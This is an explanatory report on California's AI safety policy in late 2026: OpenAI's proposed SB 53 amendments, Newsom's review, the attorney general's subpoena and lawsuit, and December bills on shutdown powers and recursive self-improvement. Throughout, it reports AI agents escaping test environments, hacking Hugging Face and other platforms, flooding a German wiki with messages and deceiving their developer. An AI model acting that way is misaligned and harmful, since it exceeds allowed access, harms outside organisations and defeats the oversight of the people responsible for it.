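By then, Anthropic was asking for stronger government powers than OpenAI had requested from California. Willing reported that Anthropic had argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments might need legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that the summer's incidents were a wake-up call to make training environments more secure. The employee was one of 1,134 people in the AI industry who had asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race, and OpenAI's pause had not convinced them that companies could do this by themselves. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"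 the employee asked, saying that only the leaders were in a position to ease off.

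## What has happened to the proposal since August 2026?

California has adopted neither of OpenAI's amendments. The Legislature ended its 2026 session on 31 August, ten days after the LinkedIn post, without changing SB 53. Since then the governor, the attorney general and several legislators have backed much stricter rules than those OpenAI proposed, but none of these stricter rules had become law by 8 December.

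### Ten days at the end of a session

Ten days is very little time to change a California law, though it can be enough for a bill that is nearly finished. Legislators rewrote much of SB 53 eight days before passing it, but they had been working on it for months. OpenAI's request needed either a new bill or an existing one whose author was willing to rewrite it. OpenAI had published roughly a sentence on each amendment, and somebody would have had to turn those into finished wording by about 28 August, because California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before the vote.

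Legislators were also busy, passing dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day alone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). No legislator appears to have introduced OpenAI's amendments or added them to another bill. OpenAI had not asked for them at the 10 August hearing.

### OpenAI's September statement and the four bills

In his article of 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for more than OpenAI had sought from California in August. He wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. They would also include shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors by themselves. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement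 was not happening yet and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it could do so safely.

Lehane referred to the SB 53 proposal only in the past tense ("As we advocated in California") and did not urge legislators to take it up when they returned. Instead he endorsed four other California bills that had already passed, so OpenAI's support could influence only whether Newsom signed them. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

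| Bill | Content | Outcome | Bearing on the gap in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks | Signed | Indirect |
| AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency | Signed | Indirect |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Signed on 10 September | None |
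| AB 1864 | Federal screening standards for companies that sell synthetic genes or the machines that make them | Unconfirmed | None |

SB 813 and AB 1405 address a weakness in OpenAI's proposal, which did not provide for anyone to check a company's monitoring. The two laws should give California a supply of qualified assessors and some protection against conflicts of interest. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. But neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an assessor, and neither would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

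SB 1119 concerns products that children already use. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill on 28 August, and he signed it the day after Lehane's article. Under the bill, a child who suffers actual harm can sue the company, a form of enforcement that SB 53 lacks for its safety rules.

AB 1864 is relevant to one of the catastrophes listed in SB 53, the creation of a biological weapon. It would make it harder for an attacker to buy the necessary genetic material, whether or not an AI model helped design it, but it does not regulate AI developers. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. If he did neither, it would become law.

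As that deadline arrived, OpenAI was also one of several companies that agreed with the White House on a non-binding framework of internal oversight and independent audits, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Lehane told Semafor that the companies would have to make their commitments more specific. The agreement does not contradict his position, since he had written three weeks earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. But only the voluntary part of his programme was now in place.

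### Newsom orders a review

Newsom's office was still defending SB 53 when Mission Local asked about the law in early September. On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to it.

Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to respond. Newsom asked how the state could require outside evaluations of models, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hacks, to what companies must report.

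This request about incidents was the first official step towards closing the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. SB 53's yearly review does not have to cover which incidents companies must report.

Kuang pointed out that some of the measures, including the kill switch, were in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. She attributed his change of mind to growing public alarm over the summer's hacks and that month's resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill all humans". Kuang also described Newsom as a likely 2028 presidential candidate, which gave him a reason to contrast California's approach with President Trump's. OpenAI's request may have made it easier for him to act, but no published account of the order credits it.

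### The October hearing and the Carnegie report

On 27 October, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Legislators questioned experts and AI executives about cases in which companies had lost control of their agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had proposed nothing specific in August, promised a "package of bills" as soon as the Legislature was back in session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). She said it was not acceptable to put models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". Other legislators asked the companies to help write the new rules.

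In a letter to Newsom that month, first reported by Politico, Anthropic had already proposed letting courts block AI systems that pose severe risks. OpenAI's August request would not have given anyone the power to stop a model.

Two weeks after the hearing, on 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published its report on putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still saw the law as a critical first step, but named three tasks for California: strengthening the organisations and methods for evaluating AI, making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement.

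Their summary does not recommend a particular incident threshold or say whether a break-in without injuries should count. It treats sorting incoming reports as a separate problem, and includes it among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. This is useful to the debate over the threshold because, if California required reports of every escape from a test environment, Cal OES would need a quick way to tell a misconfigured network from an attack on a hospital.

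Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and says they came after the work was done.

### What Newsom's administration recommended

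The Governor of California released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November, after they had consulted four outside experts on AI, governance and technology policy. They proposed that California should:

- set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, instead of letting each company set its own;
- require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
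- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI and the agencies agreed that the law should apply to models in training. But OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their own models, while the agencies wanted outsiders to test the models and verify the results. The agencies also recommended more reporting, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its public request. They cited "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms.

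The recommendation on incident reporting could close the gap or leave much of it open, depending on how legislators write it into law. The announcement does not define the new reportable incidents. Newsom's order uses the phrase "loss of control", which SB 53 already uses without defining it. If legislators only removed the requirement of death or injury, companies could still dispute whether they had lost control.

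### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta tested how far existing law could go by opening an investigation of OpenAI in early September. He also had some leverage that did not depend on SB 53. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report, he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, one of which was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

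Around 1 October, Bonta announced that his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information about the security of its models and the risks they pose. Duball quoted him as saying that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing and development. So Bonta thought the law already imposed some duties at the stage OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover.

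By 30 September, OpenAI was voluntarily disclosing more than it had asked legislators to require. It said that day that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. It notified them when its models had bypassed their security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services. These criteria are broader than the rule Lehane had proposed on 9 September, because they do not always require a model to get past security controls. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages would probably qualify for a notice under these criteria but not under Lehane's rule.

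Duball also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not mention outside evaluators, so they might not cover disclosures like these.

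On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit's two main claims are that OpenAI became a "public nuisance" by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

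Neither claim depends on SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, so Bonta does not have to show that anybody was injured or that the agents deceived OpenAI. The potential cost is also much higher than SB 53's maximum penalty. But public nuisance is an uncertain basis for a case about software. California courts have accepted it against lead paint manufacturers, whose product was in thousands of homes, while the Hugging Face attack did limited damage to a few companies. Much of Bonta's argument is about what similar models could do in the future.

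OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint about OpenAI being singled out is also a reasonable argument for legislation, because an amendment to SB 53 would bind OpenAI's competitors as well, whereas a court order would bind only OpenAI.

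### The bills of 7 December

The new Legislature met on 7 December, and senators introduced AI bills the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. Bonta and one of the senators presented a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

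That bill is Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors include Bonta and Encode, the group that co-sponsored SB 53. The fullest accounts come from Focal News, a small local news site. According to its article *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. It would cap the share of computing power used for recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

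The next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described the limits somewhat differently, as something Cal OES could impose after a finding that AI was advancing dangerously fast rather than as caps that would apply from the start. In this account, the agency could also delay a new model's internal deployment. Either version would give Cal OES a much harder job than it has now.

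Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, introduced a bill to pause work on recursive self-improvement. He also proposed that outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development, which would give the organisations created by SB 813 a compulsory role.

The provisions reported so far do not include OpenAI's amendments. Becker's bill would regulate unreleased models, but mainly to control how quickly companies build successors to them. A developer could stay within every limit on computing power and still run a hacking test without monitors. Legislators could put monitoring and stronger internal security into the safety standards that KTVU mentioned, or add them during the session.

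At the bill's launch, Bonta also said that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53. He said OpenAI had acknowledged 79 further incidents in which it lost control of its models or its models gained access to outside networks. He added that he did not expect Congress to act soon.

### What could change in 2027

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for the new AI laws before they passed. He said four legislators had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations, and that the bills would ideally pass in a special session, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision to call one will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

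Becerra called the November recommendations "a starting point that I will build on". He said he intended to work quickly with the Legislature to put standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers into law. This is the clearest commitment on reporting from anyone who will be able to sign a bill, but he has not said what "full" reporting would include.

The main dates are:

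- **Around 1 January 2027:** Cal OES and the attorney general owe their first yearly reports under SB 53, and the Department of Technology owes its first recommendations. The New York and Illinois laws take effect.
- **January:** Becerra takes office and can call a special session.
- **Mid-September:** The ordinary legislative session ends, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the last bills.
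- **1 January 2028:** Most laws passed in the ordinary session take effect. Legislators can make a law effective immediately if two-thirds of each house agree.

The first Cal OES report may contain little about the most important incidents of 2026, because companies did not have to report them. A low number of reported incidents could mean that few serious ones occurred, that the definition excluded them, or that companies failed to report them. The Department of Technology's recommendations could be more useful on a separate problem, dangerous models that fall below SB 53's computing threshold.
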